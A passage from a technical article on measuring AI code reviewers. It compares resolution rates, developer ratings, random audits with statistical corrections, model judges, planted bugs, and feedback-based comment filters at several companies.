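| False and ignored | 300 | 33% | 98 |

The measured rate is 52%, although developers fixed only 42%. A less consistent model would score even higher. A team can measure this error by running the AI reviewer five more times on the *original* code and counting how many of its comments fail to reappear.

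Uber's 65% resolution rate is fairly close to the 75% of rated comments that engineers mark as useful, but the two figures may not describe the same comments. Even if the rated comments were a random sample, ratings and resolution could agree on anywhere from 40% to 90% of them.

Uber also reports that code authors consider 51% of human comments to be about bugs and address them in the same change. The standard for the AI reviewer is looser because its comments count as addressed without the author's opinion, so its 14-point lead may come largely from this difference in definitions.

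### Cursor's comparison of products

Cursor had a language model check each comment against the merged code in public repositories. The results cover six AI reviewers, and Cynthia and colleagues studied three of the same companies' products by counting threads that someone had marked as resolved:

| AI reviewer | Judged addressed at merge (Zhao) | Thread marked resolved (Cynthia and colleagues) |
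|---|---|---|
| Cursor | 78.1% | 67.2% |
| Greptile | 63.5% | Not studied |
| CodeRabbit | 49.0% | Not studied |
| GitHub Copilot | 46.7% | 72.9% |
| Codex (OpenAI) | 45.1% | 54.8% |
| Gemini Code Assist | 30.9% | Not studied |

Cursor is 31 points ahead of Copilot on one measure and 6 points behind on the other. Chance doesn't explain the difference, because Zhao analysed more than 11,000 pull requests for every product and Cynthia and colleagues analysed thousands of comments from each. The samples differ, because Cynthia and colleagues included only Python projects with at least 1,000 stars, 1,000 pull requests and 50 contributors, while Zhao mentions no restriction beyond public code. Some developers may also close Copilot's threads without making the change, or fix what Bugbot finds without closing the thread.

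Cursor's ranking warrants caution because the company is comparing its own product with competitors' and doesn't publish the judge's error rate. The study of Beko's comments showed that a model's verdicts on comments can agree with developers no more often than chance. Cursor also chose changes to Bugbot by testing whether they raised the resolution rate, so Bugbot may be better adapted to this measure than its rivals. Finally, teams that chose Bugbot may handle comments differently from teams that chose Copilot.

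### Resolved threads on GitHub

Cynthia and colleagues analysed 54,713 comments by Copilot, Cursor and Codex in 341 projects. They counted a comment as resolved if the author, a reviewer or a maintainer had marked its thread resolved on GitHub. Marking a thread takes one click and doesn't require changing the code.

Developers also sometimes forget to mark a thread as resolved. In 114 of the 470 unresolved threads that the researchers read, the developer had accepted the comment. If developers had accepted the same share of all 15,652 unresolved comments, the overall acceptance rate would be 78% instead of 71%. Most of those comments had no reply, though, so developers may have ignored them more often than the ones the researchers read.

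Thread status also favours comments that are easy to deal with. Developers accepted 75.5% of comments that included a ready-made code change and 64.6% of those that didn't. The highest rate, 84%, was for 653 comments with no explanation at all, most of which concerned documentation, layout or names. A statistical model that included length, clarity, relevance and several other features could barely predict which comments developers would accept. (Its score was 0.58 on a scale where guessing gets 0.5 and perfect prediction gets 1.)

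An AI reviewer could raise its resolution rate by posting more small suggestions. Developers accepted about 74% of comments about maintainability, compared with 67% of comments about how the code works. This difference may explain part of Copilot's lead, because functional defects made up 18% of Copilot's resolved comments but 88% of Cursor's.

### Required labels at Beko

Before merging, Beko's developers had to label each AI comment "Resolved" if they had implemented the suggestion, "Won't fix" if it was faulty or impossible to implement, or "Closed" if they had left it for some other reason. *Automated Code Review In Practice* analyses 1,408 AI comments from three projects. Developers labelled 73.8% of them "Resolved", 21.3% "Won't fix" and the rest "Closed".

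The researchers warn that developers may have clicked "Resolved" when another label applied. The number of later code changes gives some reason to suspect this. About 1,040 comments were labeled "Resolved", but the researchers counted only 157 commits after the AI reviewer's comments, 88 before a human reviewer commented and 69 afterwards. Each commit would have had to address nearly seven comments on average, while the average pull request received fewer than four. The commit count may leave out pull requests without human comments, so these figures don't prove that developers chose the wrong label.

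Beko also asked authors to rate the automated review of each pull request from 0 to 5. The project with the lowest share of resolved comments gave the highest ratings:

| Project | Comments labelled "Resolved" | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Online shop for businesses | 55% | 4.04 |
| AI services | 90% | 3.00 |

Only 38 pull requests received a rating across all three projects, so the order of the projects could easily change with more data. Even so, a team shouldn't assume that one measure can replace the other. Developers on the AI services project may have followed comments they didn't much like, or clicked "Resolved" because it was the quickest way to merge.

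Beko and Atlassian also measured how long pull requests stayed open, with opposite results. At Beko, the average rose from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes after the AI reviewer was introduced, although it fell by about half in one project. At Atlassian, the median was 14.4 hours for pull requests with AI comments and 20.7 hours for those without. Neither company assigned the AI reviewer at random. Even with random assignment, you couldn't tell from these times whether comments were correct, because fixing a real bug and disproving a false one both take time.

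### Acceptance in replies to CodeRabbit

The CodeRabbit figures from Lin and colleagues are based on what developers wrote in reply to 31,073 comments. Of these replies, 36.4% accepted the comment, 56.3% rejected it, and 7.3% started a discussion. GPT-5.1 sorted most of the replies, and its labels matched the researchers' well on a sample of 297 (kappa of 0.74).

A reply counts as acceptance if it shows that the developer intends to act, even in a later pull request, as in "I opened issue #9080". This rule includes fixes that a check of the merged code would miss, but it also includes fixes that developers promise but never make.

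Lin and colleagues defined rejection much more broadly. They told the model to choose "discussion" only if the reply tagged another person, and to treat everything else that didn't accept the comment as a rejection. Cynthia and colleagues quote a developer who asked an AI reviewer, "are you sure?", and told it to check how a file was used. Under these rules, that reply would be a rejection, although the developer hadn't made up their mind. The 56.3% therefore probably overestimates how often developers who replied had decided against a comment.

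The bigger problem is that 91% of CodeRabbit's comments had no reply, so the data leaves out developers who fixed a bug without replying. If none of the comments without a reply led to a fix, the acceptance rate for all comments would be 3%, and if all of them did, it would be 94%. Zhao's figure of 49% for CodeRabbit is within that range, so the two results don't contradict each other.

### Correct comments that developers leave alone

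A review comment can be correct even if developers don't change the code in response. When Bugbot left its trial phase in July 2025, developers resolved, before merging, 52% of the bugs it reported. Zhao writes that this indicated "the rest were false positives". By the same reasoning, 56% of human reviewers' comments at Atlassian would be wrong, because their colleagues didn't change the code in the next commit.

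Developers' explanations also don't support treating every unresolved or rejected comment as incorrect. Of the 470 unresolved threads that Cynthia and colleagues read, 67 concerned incorrect suggestions. In another 37, the AI reviewer objected to behaviour that the developer wanted, and in 12 the code already dealt with the problem. Counting all of these as false positives gives 116, or 25%. Developers called 12.6% of Cursor's comments incorrect and defended the code as a deliberate choice in response to 32%. Lin and colleagues found a higher rate for CodeRabbit. Developers said that 43% of the comments they rejected described a problem that didn't exist.

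If 25% to 43% of Bugbot's unresolved findings were false, false positives would have made up 12% to 21% of all its findings instead of 48%. This range is rough because it assumes that every resolved finding was correct and that developers who reply have the same reasons as those who don't. Developers may be more likely to ignore an obviously false comment than to answer it, which would make the true share higher.

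Some comments don't ask for a change. Asada, Nakasaka and colleagues (2026), in *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production*, studied Kleene, an AI reviewer at the Japanese company GA technologies that applies rules learned from past reviews. Of the 79 comments they read, 45 requested no change. One pointed out repeated code but asked for nothing, because a note in the code and an open issue already mentioned it. Such a comment can be correct, but it gives a developer nothing to resolve. A team should leave such comments out of its resolution rate or report them separately.

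### Threads closed without a repair

The opposite error is to count a problem as solved when it is still there. Alenezi (2026), in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, gives the example of a function that should reject every quantity that isn't positive. A reviewer notices that it accepts −3, and the code then goes through four more versions:

| Version | Change | Has the commented line changed? | Is the problem solved? |
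|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The author reformats the line | Yes | No |
| 2 | A new check rejects negative numbers but accepts zero | Yes | No |
| 3 | A separate function rejects both | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | An edit to that function lets zero through again | Yes | No |

Checking whether a line changed would give the wrong answer for three of the four versions. A test that tries only −3 would be wrong about versions 2 and 4, because versions 2, 3 and 4 would all pass it.

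Alenezi built 441 such histories from small Python programs and checked every version with a full set of tests. The original problem was still present in 631 versions. A rule that counts a comment as resolved once its line changes, and never reopens it, wrongly marked the problem as resolved in 460 of those, or 72.9%. (The match with Copilot's 72.9% is a coincidence.) The rule also left the comment open in 41 versions where the code's author had fixed the problem without changing the commented line.

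Alenezi wrote the histories to include many cosmetic edits, partial fixes and later relapses, so the 72.9% is not an estimate of how often this happens on GitHub. A different mix would give a different rate. The experiment does show that each of these ordinary edits can make the rule give a wrong result.

Rerunning three well-chosen tests whenever relevant code changed reduced the share of wrongly cleared versions to 11%. This works for bugs that a test can reproduce, but not for comments about readability or design. People can still disagree about what counts as a fix. Two independently written sets of tests gave different results for 92 of 1,284 versions, partly because some comments were ambiguous.

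A developer may also be right to click "resolve" after confirming that a warning is mistaken, but thread status then records the same success as it would for a real bug fix.

### Fixes by coding agents

When a coding agent applies a comment, the resolution rate rises whether or not the comment was correct. The agent may have checked the claim first, but the edit alone doesn't show that it did. A model judge wouldn't necessarily catch an incorrect comment, since it judges whether the code now does what the comment asked.

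In this invented example, 70% of an AI reviewer's comments are correct. Developers change the code after 60% of the correct comments and 10% of the incorrect ones, while agents do so after 95% of both kinds.

| Who handles the comments | Resolution rate | Rise if correctness improves by 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 45% | 2.5 points |
| Half developers, half agents | 70% | 1.25 points |
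| Agents | 95% | None |

The team's resolution rate could rise by 25 points without any improvement in the comments. From then on, the rate would be half as sensitive to real improvements, and if agents handled everything, it would contain no information about correctness.

Asada and colleagues describe Kleene, a system that developers run on their own code before opening a pull request. In 273 of 942 sessions, developers used an automatic mode, in which Kleene fixes the code and records the result without asking them. The researchers therefore do not treat "fixed" as a sign that a developer accepted the comment. They also found that one edit can count several times. Of 190 rule-based comments marked as fixed, 58 shared a file and line with another fixed comment from the same session.

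AI agents also resolve comment threads. Cynthia and colleagues excluded from their analysis of usefulness the 1,627 comments that only an AI agent had resolved, about 4% of those marked as resolved. That share has probably grown since they collected the data in early 2026. Copilot can now resolve its own comments automatically, and Alenezi notes that GitHub hasn't published the criteria for this.

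A team can reduce this problem by recording who made each edit and who closed each thread. It could then report separate resolution rates for changes that developers made themselves, agents' changes that a developer checked, and agents' changes that nobody checked. Only the first two involve a person's judgement, and the second may involve very little if the developer approves many edits at once.

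### When ratings, resolution and replies disagree

Each measure records a different part of a developer's response:

| Measure | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | Whether the developer liked the comment | The reason, and the opinions of the many developers who don't click |
| Resolution | Whether the code changed, the complaint went away or someone closed the thread, depending on the method | Correct comments that developers chose not to act on, and whether the fixes were necessary |
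| Replies | The developer's stated reason | Fixes and dismissals without a reply, and whether the reason is true |

A specific reply is usually more informative about a single review comment than a thumbs down or an unchanged line, because it gives a reason that someone can check. If a developer replies that the server already limits the number of requests, for example, a colleague can look at the server code.

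When the measures point in different directions, the combination can suggest what to check:

| What the team sees | Likely explanations | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up, but no code change | The developer postponed the fix, was only acknowledging the comment, or later found it to be false | Replies and later pull requests |
| Thumbs down, but the code changed | The comment was correct but trivial, an agent applied it, or the edit was unrelated | Who made the edit, and what it did |
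| Thread resolved, but no code change | The developer wanted to merge, rejected the comment, or fixed the problem elsewhere | The merged code |
| Reply calls the comment false, but the code changed | The developer made the code clearer to prevent the same misunderstanding, or changed their mind | The order of the reply and the edit |
| Approval rate steady, resolution rate up | Agents are handling more comments, or the AI reviewer is posting easier ones | Resolution by type of comment and by who made the edit |
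| Approval rate up, resolution rate down | The comments are more persuasive but less often correct, or developers are postponing more fixes | The correctness of a sample of approved comments that led to no change |

Suppose a team switches models and its approval rate rises from 70% to 78% while its resolution rate falls from 45% to 40%. The team would keep the new model if it looked only at approval, but developers may be approving plausible comments and then finding out they are wrong when they try to fix the code. They may also be postponing the fixes, which is the better explanation if the approved comments that led to no change are mostly correct. If many of those comments are false, the higher approval rate is a reason to distrust the new model's ratings.

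## Correcting the ratings with a random audit

A team can estimate what share of the AI's review comments are correct by picking some at random and having people check each one against the code and label it correct or incorrect. A few hundred of these reference labels give an estimate to within about 5 percentage points, and the estimate covers comments that no developer rated. Careful checking is slow, so it matters which comments the team labels and whether developers' ratings or a model's verdicts can reduce the number of labels needed.

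### Drawing and labelling the sample

1. List every comment that the AI reviewer posted in the chosen period. After the cut-off for late ratings, divide the list into thumbs up, thumbs down and unrated.
2. Have a computer draw a random sample from each group. Swapping a hard comment for an easier one brings back selection bias.
3. Mix the samples together and hide the ratings, replies and later commits. Labellers should see the repository as it was when the AI reviewer commented.
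4. Ask two people who neither wrote nor reviewed the change to label each comment separately, running tests where possible.
5. Have a third person settle disagreements, but keep the original labels so that the team can report how often the two people agreed.
6. Weight each group's result by its size.

The labellers need written rules before they start, such as how to judge a comment that makes one true claim and one false one. Tantithamthavorn and colleagues used a strict rule, counting a comment as a hallucination if even one claim lacked support. A team could judge only the main claim instead, as long as it applies the same rule throughout. The labellers also need a "can't tell" option. If they can't decide on 8 of 200 unrated comments, and unrated comments make up 90% of the total, the overall estimate is uncertain by another 3.6 percentage points.

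Auditors should judge whether each comment's claim is true, not whether the comment was welcome. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026), a study of reviews of the instruction files that developers write for coding agents, checked each claim against the code and documentation. After double labelling and settling disagreements, the researchers removed 25 of 1,987 substantive comments as false. It is also worth recording how much context each comment depends on, as the annotators for *AACR-Bench* did, because outside labellers are most likely to make mistakes when the answer depends on distant code.

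A test that reproduces the reported bug is usually enough to confirm it. A passing test is weaker evidence that the bug is absent, since it may never reach the faulty case. Labellers who get help from a coding agent should check what it ran. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, asked an agent to judge 300 short programs. The agent ran commands for 171 of them, and in 168 of those cases it replaced the program with its own fix and tested only the fix.

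If each label takes 10 minutes, labelling 400 comments twice takes about 133 hours, not counting settling disagreements. Most teams would have time to do this only a few times a year or after a change of model.

### Weighting the groups

In an invented week, an AI reviewer posts 10,000 comments. Developers rate 1,000 of them and approve of 750, so the approval rate is 75%. The team labels 400 comments:

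| Group | Comments | Labelled | Correct in the sample | Estimated correct in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up | 750 | 100 | 88% | 660 |
| Thumbs down | 250 | 100 | 40% | 100 |
| Unrated | 9,000 | 200 | 70% | 6,300 |

The last column adds up to 7,060, so about 70.6% of all comments are correct. Pooling the 400 labels without weights would give 67%, because thumbs-down comments make up a quarter of the sample but only 2.5% of the week's comments.

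With W as a group's share of all comments, p as the share correct in its sample and n as the number labelled, the 95% margin is:

margin = 1.96 × √[sum over groups of W² × p(1 − p)/n]

This gives a margin of error of 5.7 points, and 99% of the variance comes from the unrated group. The interval, about 65% to 76%, includes the 75% approval rate, so the audit doesn't prove that the approval rate is too high. But it gives a far narrower range than the worst-case bounds for unrated comments.

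The labels also show how reliable the ratings are. An estimated 76% of the rated comments are correct, which is close to the approval rate only because the two kinds of rating error nearly cancel. Developers approved of about 90 incorrect comments and rejected about 100 correct ones. Sensitivity is therefore 87% (660/760), and specificity is 63% (150/240).

### Splitting the labels between groups

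The overall margin of error is narrowest when the team labels more comments from groups that are large or have a mix of correct and incorrect comments. Under Neyman allocation, the number labeled in each group is proportional to W × √[p(1 − p)], where W is the group's share of all comments and p is the proportion of its comments that are correct. Here, the team would label about 22 thumbs-up comments, 11 thumbs-down comments and 367 unrated ones.

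| How the team picks 400 comments | Margin for all comments | Margin for thumbs-down comments |
|---|---|---|
| 100 up, 100 down, 200 unrated | 5.7 points | 10 points |
| 22 up, 11 down, 367 unrated (best split) | 4.4 points | About 29 points |
| 30 up, 10 down, 360 unrated (in proportion to size) | 4.4 points | About 30 points |
| At random, ignoring ratings | 4.5 points | About 30 points |

Even the best split saves only about 12 labels in 400 compared with ignoring the ratings. The ratings separate correct comments from incorrect ones fairly well in this example, but 90% of comments have no rating. If developers had rated every comment and the 88% and 40% rates still applied, sampling in proportion to group size would cut the margin from 4.2 points to 3.7. A simple random sample would need about 520 labels to match that.

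Sparse ratings are more useful for finding bad types of comment. In the example, 60% of thumbs-down comments are incorrect, compared with 30% of unrated ones. Suppose 400 of the week's comments warn about race conditions, and developers rate 40 of them, 30 with a thumbs down. A random sample of 400 from all the week's comments would contain only about 16 of these warnings, too few to judge them. The 30 thumbs down give the team a reason to label 50 more race-condition warnings. The team should report those labels separately, because adding them to the random sample would distort the overall estimate.

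The best split also depends on the share of correct comments in each group, which the team doesn't know until it has labelled some. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested ways to choose the split from a small pilot. On one dataset, a cautious version reduced the average squared error for 17 of 19 systems, but its 95% intervals contained the true score only 88% to 94% of the time. They suggest starting by sampling each group in proportion to its size, which needs no pilot.

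### Adding a model judge

A model judge can give a verdict on every comment, including the 9,000 that developers didn't rate. HalluJudge costs about $0.009 per comment, or $90 for the week, although it judges groundedness instead of correctness. A judge's raw score is biased, but a team can measure the average error on its audited comments and subtract it. This method is called prediction-powered inference:

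corrected share = judge's share in the rest − (judge's share in the audit − labellers' share in the audit)

Suppose the team labels a simple random sample of 400 comments and finds 280 correct, or 70%. The judge marks 252 of those 280 as correct, along with 36 of the 120 incorrect ones. That makes 288 of 400, or 72%, which is 2 points too high. If the judge marks 73% of the other 9,600 comments as correct, the corrected share is 73 − 2 = 71%.

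A tuned version, which *PPI++* (2023) introduced, gives the judge only as much weight as it deserves:

corrected share = labellers' share in the audit + λ × (judge's share in the rest − judge's share in the audit)

With λ at 0 the formula ignores the judge, and with λ at 1 it is the same as the original method. The best value depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow the labels, and here it is 0.6. The team could also use the judge's sensitivity (90%) and specificity (70%) in the Rogan–Gladen formula. The methods give these results:

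| Method | Estimate | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Audit alone | 70.0% | 4.5 points |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 71.7% | 6.0 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 71.0% | 4.0 points |
| Tuned version | 70.6% | 3.6 points |

The Rogan–Gladen correction does worse than the audit alone. It uses the 400 labels only to estimate the judge's error rates, and does not directly use the fact that 70% of a random sample were correct. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that with large samples the correction always has higher variance than prediction-powered inference.

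The idea is much older than language models. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *No Free Lunch* that survey statisticians call the original method the difference estimator and the tuned one a regression estimator.

### When a judge saves labels

The untuned method helps only if the judge's errors vary less than the labels. If the judge's average bias is small and it has scored far more comments than people have labelled, this roughly means it must disagree with the labellers on less than p(1 − p) of comments, where p is the share of comments that are correct. With 70% of comments correct, the limit is 21%, and the judge in the example disagrees on 16%. A judge with 80% sensitivity and 60% specificity would disagree on 26% and would widen the margin of error from 4.5 points to 5.1. If 90% of comments were correct, the limit would be only 9%.

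For the tuned method, the important number is ρ², the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the labels. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for the effective sample size, where n is the number of labelled comments and N is the total:

effective sample size = n / [1 − ρ² × (1 − n/N)]

In the example ρ² is 0.375, so the 400 labels give an estimate as precise as 625 labels would on their own. Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4 and advises against using a judge whose ρ² is below 0.2. The team should also have at least 30 labels, and should write and adjust the judge's prompt on comments outside the audit, because tuning the prompt until the judge agrees with the audit would make the measured error too small.

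The correction is needed even when agreement is high. In Arawjo's simulations, comparisons based on the raw verdicts of a judge with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 produced a false positive about 37% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

Mani and colleagues show that tuning can do worse than using the labels alone when the sample is small, because the team has to estimate λ from the same few labels, although *PPI++* describes tuning as "essentially never worse". For normally distributed data, tuning helps only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2), which is about 0.19 with 30 labels and 0.05 with 400. The threshold for yes-or-no labels is more complicated, but combining a weak judge with a tiny audit is risky for both kinds of data. Using the same labels to choose λ and calculate the estimate can also make the interval too narrow. One remedy is to choose λ on half of the labels, apply it to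 the other half, then swap the halves and average the results.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that the gain can't exceed 1/(1 − ρ²), however many verdicts the team collects. They also show that if the judge is right less often than the model it evaluates, the labels can't be worth more than twice as many labels without the judge. For code review, this means a judge becomes less useful as the AI reviewer improves. If 90% of comments were correct and the judge had the same error rates as before, the 400 labels would be worth about 520 instead of 625.

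A simpler method is to use the same verdicts to divide comments into those the judge calls correct and those it calls incorrect, sample both groups in proportion to their size, and weight the results. In the example this gives a margin of about 3.5 points, as good as the tuned method. If the judge gives graded scores, the team can use more groups. Liu and colleagues found that after sorting items into ten score groups, correcting for the judge's error reduced the average squared error by only another 1% to 5% in their main tests. Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024), in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, combine grouping and correction, and report much narrower intervals than correction alone gives. The two results are compatible because Liu and colleagues compared the combination with grouping alone.

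### A separate audit for each model

Labels from one model's comments may not correct the judge's errors on another model's comments. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had language models judge two smaller models' answers to exam questions. On biology questions, one judge's sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.38 for one model's answers but only 1.09 for the other's, barely above the 1 expected from guessing. Using shared error rates to correct both models' biology scores produced a confident result in favour of the less accurate model.

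Separate audits need many labels. With 400 labels per model and about 70% of comments correct, the margin of error on the difference between models is 6.3 percentage points. An 80% chance of detecting a rise from 70% to 75% requires about 1,250 labels per model, or roughly 800 with a judge as good as the one in the example. A smaller team may be able to rule out only a large drop in correctness after switching models.

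### Errors in the reference labels

The margins above are calculated as if every label were correct. Suppose labellers reject 2% of correct comments and accept 20% of incorrect ones because they sound plausible. A true share of 70.6% would then appear as 75%. Adding labels wouldn't fix this, and prediction-powered inference would adjust the judge's estimate towards 75%. Double labelling doesn't catch mistakes that both labellers make.

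If two labellers agree on only about half of the comments, as one pair of experts did in the study by Pereira and colleagues, the team should rewrite the labelling rules and label the comments again, because a third person's vote would decide many of the labels almost arbitrarily. The team can also report the share of comments that both labellers independently called correct and the share that at least one did. If both accept 60% of comments and they split on another 20%, the share counted as correct will be between 60% and 80%, depending on how the team settles disagreements.

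Even labels backed by tests can be wrong. Farrag repeated an earlier study in which models judged whether short programs met their written requirements. In one benchmark, the test code defined checks but never ran them, so all 533 supposedly correct programs and 252 supposedly buggy ones passed. Across all the benchmarks, stronger tests or counterexamples contradicted the labels of 3.3% of the 1,027 distinct programs.

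Farrag removed the problem cases and ran the experiment on the rest, which included Java versions of some tasks. Further checks found defects in 79 of the 424 "correct" programs that had passed the audit. When asked only for a verdict, the models seemed to reject 10.6% of correct programs under the original audited labels, but correcting the labels lowered the figure to 3.7%. Most of the apparent false alarms therefore came from bad labels or from models detecting bugs that the tests had missed. The true rate may be a little above 3.7%, because Farrag mainly searched programs that the models had rejected and could have missed defects in those they accepted.

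Rechecking only the disputed cases can raise the judge's measured accuracy but can't lower it, because nobody looks for mistakes in the cases where the judge and the labellers agree. In the example audit, they disagree on 64 of 400 comments. If the team rechecks those 64 but not the other 336, and decides that the judge was right about 20, the judge's measured accuracy rises from 84% to 89%. *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026), a study of AI reviewers and faulty patches, avoids this problem by checking every label against rules fixed in advance. A team that can't recheck every case should recheck a random sample of the agreed cases along with the disputed ones.

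### Planted bugs

An audit of posted comments can't reveal bugs that the AI reviewer missed. One way to measure those is to plant bugs in copies of old pull requests:

1. Choose bugs like those the company has had before.
2. Confirm each one with a test that passes on the original code and fails on the altered copy.
3. Run the AI reviewer with its normal filters.
4. Have a person decide whether any comment describes the planted bug.

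The judges in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* could count a concern as found only if they quoted the passage that raised it. The same rule would stop a vague warning about "edge cases" from counting as finding a specific bug. If the AI reviewer finds 70 of 100 planted bugs, the 95% Wilson interval for its recall on bugs of that kind is 60% to 78%.

Planted bugs can be much easier to find than real ones. The six models in Farrag's study, mostly small and cheap, accepted only about 1% of the buggy programs. Those programs were short functions with written requirements, while a real pull request can change many files and depend on code outside the diff.

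### Bugs found after merging

Real bugs that reached production are a harder test. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) collected such bugs from open-source projects. They started from a fix for a reported bug, found the lines it changed, and used the version history to find the pull request that had last edited those lines. They then gave AI reviewers that pull request without mentioning a bug. The best reviewer, based on Claude Opus 5, described the bug in its top five comments in 64.2% of cases, compared with 79.6% for bugs that human reviewers had caught before merging.

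The last pull request to edit a line may only have reformatted it, not introduced the bug. Yang and colleagues had a model check 1,168 of the strongest links, and 736 passed. They later inspected 40 bugs from the finished collection, including some caught before merging, and judged 37 to be real bugs that a reviewer could have detected. A team that traces its own incidents should check each link by hand, which is feasible for a few dozen links.

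Lists of known bugs stay incomplete even after repeated expert checks. Zhang and colleagues report that each new round of checks on the same 50 pull requests found real issues that the previous round had missed. Recall on known bugs may therefore differ from recall on all bugs, especially if the unknown ones are harder to find.

Measuring recall as the share of production bugs that the AI reviewer had flagged during review is also misleading, because developers fix many flagged bugs before merging. Suppose a batch of pull requests contains 100 bugs and the AI reviewer flags 60. Developers fix 50 of those before merging, and nobody catches any others. Of the 50 bugs that reach production, the AI reviewer had flagged only 10, or 20%, although its recall was 60%. The more correct comments developers act on, the lower this measure falls. A team can avoid the problem by running the AI reviewer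 on pull requests from before it was introduced, or by counting the bugs that developers fixed because of its comments along with those that reached production.

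## Using ratings to tune the reviewer

A team that only watches its approval rate leaves the comments as they are. Many teams go further and use developers' reactions to decide which comments the AI reviewer posts. The approval rate then becomes a target as well as a measurement, and there are several ways to raise it:

| Way to raise the approval rate | Share of comments that are correct | Bugs found |
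|---|---|---|
| Remove false comments | Up | Unchanged |
| Remove comments that are true but trivial | Down, if false comments remain | Unchanged |
| Remove a type of comment that developers often reject but that finds serious bugs | Up or down | Down |
| Make false comments more persuasive | Unchanged | Unchanged |

Only the first reliably makes the comments more accurate. Economists call the general problem Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target. Google suppressed comments linked to 17 guidelines, and people had picked those links by hand. Greptile, Cursor, Uber and Atlassian have automated much of this work.

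### Greptile's filter

Greptile sells an AI reviewer that used to post up to 10 comments on a pull request with 20 changes, and developers began to ignore all of them. In a December 2024 talk, Greptile reported that about 19% of its past comments were good, 2% were incorrect and 79% were "nits", which were true but didn't matter to the developer. Prompting the model to post fewer nits also led it to post fewer critical comments. Asking a model to rate each comment's severity from 1 to 10 gave nearly random results.

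The solution that worked uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The system keeps a separate store of past comments for each team and handles a new comment in three steps:

1. Compute the comment's embedding.
2. Count how many downvoted comments in the team's store are very similar to it, and how many upvoted ones.
3. Block the comment if it resembles at least three downvoted comments and fewer than three upvoted ones.

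Within two weeks, the share of comments that developers addressed before merging rose from 19% to over 55%. This increase doesn't measure how many useful comments the filter blocked. Suppose there were 100 comments before filtering, and developers addressed 19 of them. The rate would rise to 56% if the filter kept all 19 and cut the total to 34, but also if it kept only 10 of them and cut the total to 18.

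By Greptile's count, 98% of the comments were already correct, so the filter could hardly have made them more accurate. Removing every nit and nothing else would give developers a much better tool, but it would lower the share of correct comments to 90%, because only 21 of the 100 comments would remain and 2 of those would be incorrect.

Early bad luck can have a lasting effect, because a blocked type of comment can't collect new upvotes. Suppose a team would approve of 70% of comments of one type, and the filter treats them all as similar. If ratings are independent, there is a 16% chance that three downvotes arrive before three upvotes. Comments with similar wording can also differ in correctness, so three false warnings about null values could block a later warning that is correct.

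### Cursor's learned rules

Greptile's filter can only remove comments, while Cursor's Bugbot turns feedback into written rules that can also lead it to post new ones. According to Zhao, these rules come from downvotes, replies in which developers explain what was wrong with a comment, and human reviewers' comments about problems that Bugbot missed. Bugbot drafts candidate rules, tests them on new pull requests, and activates a rule once it has enough evidence. It can disable a rule that keeps drawing negative reactions, and developers can edit or delete rules themselves.

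Cursor's *Bugbot Learned Rules and MCP Support* announced the learned rules feature in April 2026. Zhao credits offline experiments for all of the rise in Bugbot's resolution rate from 52% to 78% and gives no separate figure for the rules. More than 110,000 repositories had learning turned on and had produced about 44,000 rules in total, so at least 60% of those repositories had no rule yet.

A written rule is easier to check than a similarity score because a team can read it. But a model that writes rules from feedback may add things that nobody said. Asada and colleagues traced 12 of the rules that Kleene uses back to the human review discussions behind them. Later comments cited 56 passages from those rules as reasons. Of these, 2 stated what a reviewer had written, 38 added conditions or steps, and 16 had no identifiable source.

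Of 464 rules that had a chance to be used, Kleene cited only 259 in at least one draft comment, and only 94 led to a recorded code change. Before adding a rule, the system tests whether it produces a comment where it should, but not whether it also produces comments where it doesn't apply. Cursor hasn't published how much evidence a Bugbot rule needs or whether it tests rules for these unwanted comments.

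### Uber's category suppression

Uber uses a classifier to give each comment a category, such as "correctness:null-check" or "readability:naming", and drops categories that developers have found of little value. Before this step, a model gives each comment a confidence score. Uber sets the minimum score separately for each language, category and component of the reviewer, using developers' feedback and its own evaluations.

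Roy Choudhary and colleagues report that engineers consistently gave poor ratings to comments about readability, style, minor logging changes and small performance gains. Comments about correctness bugs and missing error handling scored well, especially when they included an example or a link to internal documentation.

The researchers give no usefulness or resolution rates from before the suppression, so its effect is unknown. Uber has a target of keeping the usefulness rate above 75% as it adds languages.

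Company-wide categories collect ratings faster than Greptile's single-team stores, so chance has less influence. But a team that wants comments about naming may lose them because other teams don't want them. Uber's benchmark of known issues should reveal any bugs the reviewer no longer reports, provided it includes bugs from the suppressed categories.

### Atlassian's ranker

Atlassian trained ModernBERT, a small language model, on more than 53,000 past comments to predict whether a comment will lead to a code change. Each comment was labelled by whether the code's author later changed the commented line. This "comment ranker" scores each new comment from 0 to 1, and the system posts only those above a threshold, which Atlassian chose through live randomised tests.

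Training the ranker on whether developers changed the code gives a label even to comments that nobody rated. With the ranker in place, developers changed the code after 40–45% of comments, compared with about 45% for human reviewers' comments. Atlassian doesn't give the rate from before the ranker. The clearest evidence that training matters comes from after the company-wide rollout, when retraining the ranker on 53,000 comments instead of about 10,000 brought the rate back up from about 33% to about 40%.

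The ranker scores each comment from its text alone, without access to the code. Two comments with the same text get the same score, even if one describes a real bug and the other is a false alarm. The ranker can learn which kinds of comment lead to changes, but it can't check whether a comment's claim is true. Comments that score too low to be posted get no label, so training can't correct the ranker when it wrongly rejects one.

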